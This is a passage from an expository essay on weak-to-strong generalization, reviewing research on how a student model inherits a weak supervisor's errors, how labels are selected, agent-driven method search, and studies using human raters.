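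The convexity assumption holds if we train only a network's final linear layer, but not necessarily if we train the whole network. The assumption that the student can represent the truth is harder to check. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the weak and strong models in simulations, the misfit matched the student's loss instead of its gain.

The gain was close to the misfit in their other simulations and in predictions of molecular properties. They also used the rule to choose among eight supervisors for a student predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat. Subtracting the misfit from each supervisor's error correctly identified the supervisor with the best student. But that student's error was 1.07, above the exact theorem's limit of 0.90, so the theorem's assumptions held only approximately.

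For yes-or-no judgments, disagreement guarantees much less. If a supervisor is right 80% of the time and the student gives a different answer on 10% of items, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar two-sided limit for classifiers that give probabilities. It also points out that ordinary training penalises the student for disagreeing with the supervisor, even though a student that never disagrees can't improve on the supervisor.

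A guaranteed gain may still leave a large error. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses a model of the problem in which brief training on biased labels does not converge on the truth, no matter how many labels there are.

### Choosing supervisors by what the student inherits

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, worked out which of a supervisor's errors reach the student. For squared error and the simplest kind of linear student,

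student's error = the part of the supervisor's error that the student can reproduce + the error it would make even with correct labels

The student learns only the part of the supervisor's error that it can reproduce. Suppose the student would make no error if trained on correct labels. One supervisor has an error of 10, of which the student can reproduce 1, and another has an error of 4, all of which the student can reproduce. The student's error is then 1 with the first supervisor's labels and 4 with the second's, so it learns more from the less accurate supervisor.

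Choosing raters by efficiency can go wrong in the same way. If the wavering rater's *a* rose from 1 to 1.5, that rater's efficiency would fall to 25%, below the narrow rater's 40%. A company choosing one rater to label training data would presumably pick the narrow rater. Yet with enough labels, the wavering rater's student would reach an efficiency of 80%, compared with 50% for the narrow rater's. The narrow rater is better for a company that uses the verdicts directly.

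Li and Cai also proved that unlabelled data can't always reveal which supervisor to trust. They constructed two situations that look identical to anyone without the correct answers. In one, a student trained on a certain supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor, and in the other it does worse. A small set of correct labels can resolve the question, and the number needed depends on how much uncertainty remains after using the unlabelled data.

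Li and Cai tested the theory only on artificial data. In one test, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. They leave open whether real supervisors behave this way. They also assume a linear student and squared error, so their results don't directly cover a large language model whose layers all change during training.

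### Which labels to keep

Other researchers have recently tried to avoid training the strong model on bad labels. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that some weak labels harm the strong model. They trained a classifier to recognise questions that the strong model can already answer, and used the model's own answers as labels for those questions. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small set of correct labels to train a network that predicts, from the supervisor's internal activity, which of its other labels are right. Confidence ratings might serve a similar purpose for human raters, whose internal activity can't be read this way.

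In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents search for better training methods. The supervisor and student were both small open models, and the task was to predict which chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

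One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 78%, resembles the analysis of a rater. It estimates how the supervisor's hit and false-alarm rates vary with features of the item, such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the strong model's prediction matches the supervisor's label. It then combines each label with the strong model's prediction, giving the label less weight where the supervisor seems unreliable.

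The agents couldn't see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. People supervising a model on questions they can't answer would get no such feedback. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks, but another method failed on programming. When the researchers tried the method with the 78% PGR on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which could easily have been chance.

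A student can perform worse than its supervisor, which makes the performance gap recovered (PGR) negative. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that this sometimes happens when the items the supervisor labels differ from the ones it was trained on. Raters face a similar change whenever they start judging outputs from a new AI model.

A weak supervisor might also be more useful as a critic than as a labeller. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small model critiqued a larger model's answers, and the larger model then revised them. On an instruction-following test, at least one of 16 attempts was right for 90.8% of items with critiques and 77.8% without them. The figure was still 88.0% when the researchers deliberately reused critiques that had turned right answers into wrong ones, so much of the gain may have come from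 having another try. But on hard science questions, these harmful critiques eliminated the whole gain (83.3%, against 83.8% without critiques and 90.4% with ordinary ones). When training the larger model, the researchers kept only critiques that led to a correct answer, so this method also needs some ground truth.

### Tests with human supervisors

Burns and colleagues suggested checking their results by having third-grade children supervise the strongest models. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) instead put adults under time pressure. Online workers had one or two minutes to write a response to each of 1,000 instructions. Ye and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B, a large open model, on these responses. Workers then had between 30 seconds and a minute to compare each pair of responses.

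The researchers used the comparisons in two ways. The first was a common form of preference training, which adjusts the model towards the responses people choose. The second was to repair the training data. They split the workers' responses into two halves, trained a model on each half and had it write new responses to the instructions in the other half. A new response could replace the old one if a worker preferred it, up to a tenth of the data per round. They then retrained the model from scratch.

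In each of two rounds, workers chose the model's response over the human one with at least moderate confidence about 20% of the time. In one case, a worker asked to explain a random forest (a machine-learning method) had written that it was a forest missing from maps, and another worker replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Repairing the data improved the model more than preference training did.

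This method relies on raters having a positive d'. If the new responses are better than the old ones on average, the data improve as long as raters pick the better response more than half the time. Raters who prefer wrong answers, as in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, could make the data worse. The workers' comparisons seem to have been fairly reliable, since the results resembled simulations in which a small model wrote the original responses but the comparisons were always right.

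Ye and colleagues didn't measure the workers' efficiency. They used GPT-4o to score the final models, and its scores may favor some of the same qualities the workers favored. The study therefore can't show how the workers' use of evidence affected what the model learned.

Measuring that would require a task with thousands of items with known answers, on which raters often err and a model trained on correct labels does well. Pairs of answers like those of Zhao and colleagues would be suitable, since people often failed to identify GPT-5's answer and a simple classifier rarely failed. However, 120 pairs are far too few to train a student on. Raters would have to judge some items twice so that the experimenter could estimate their internal noise as well as their cue weights. The test items would have to be new to the student, and the experimenter should choose a training method before seeing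 any results on them.

The experimenter would also need a comparison set of labels for each group of raters, with the same hit and false-alarm rates but randomly placed errors. If a student trained on the comparison set did much better than one trained on the raters' own labels, the difference would show how much the pattern of the raters' errors reduced the student's performance. Repeating the training with labels from several separate groups of raters would show whether the difference was due to chance.

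Such a study could also test the prediction that a student's efficiency will be close to its raters' r². A student that did clearly better would probably be using knowledge from its earlier training, as the larger students in Burns and colleagues' experiments seem to have done. A student that did worse would most likely have had too few labels to average out the noise.
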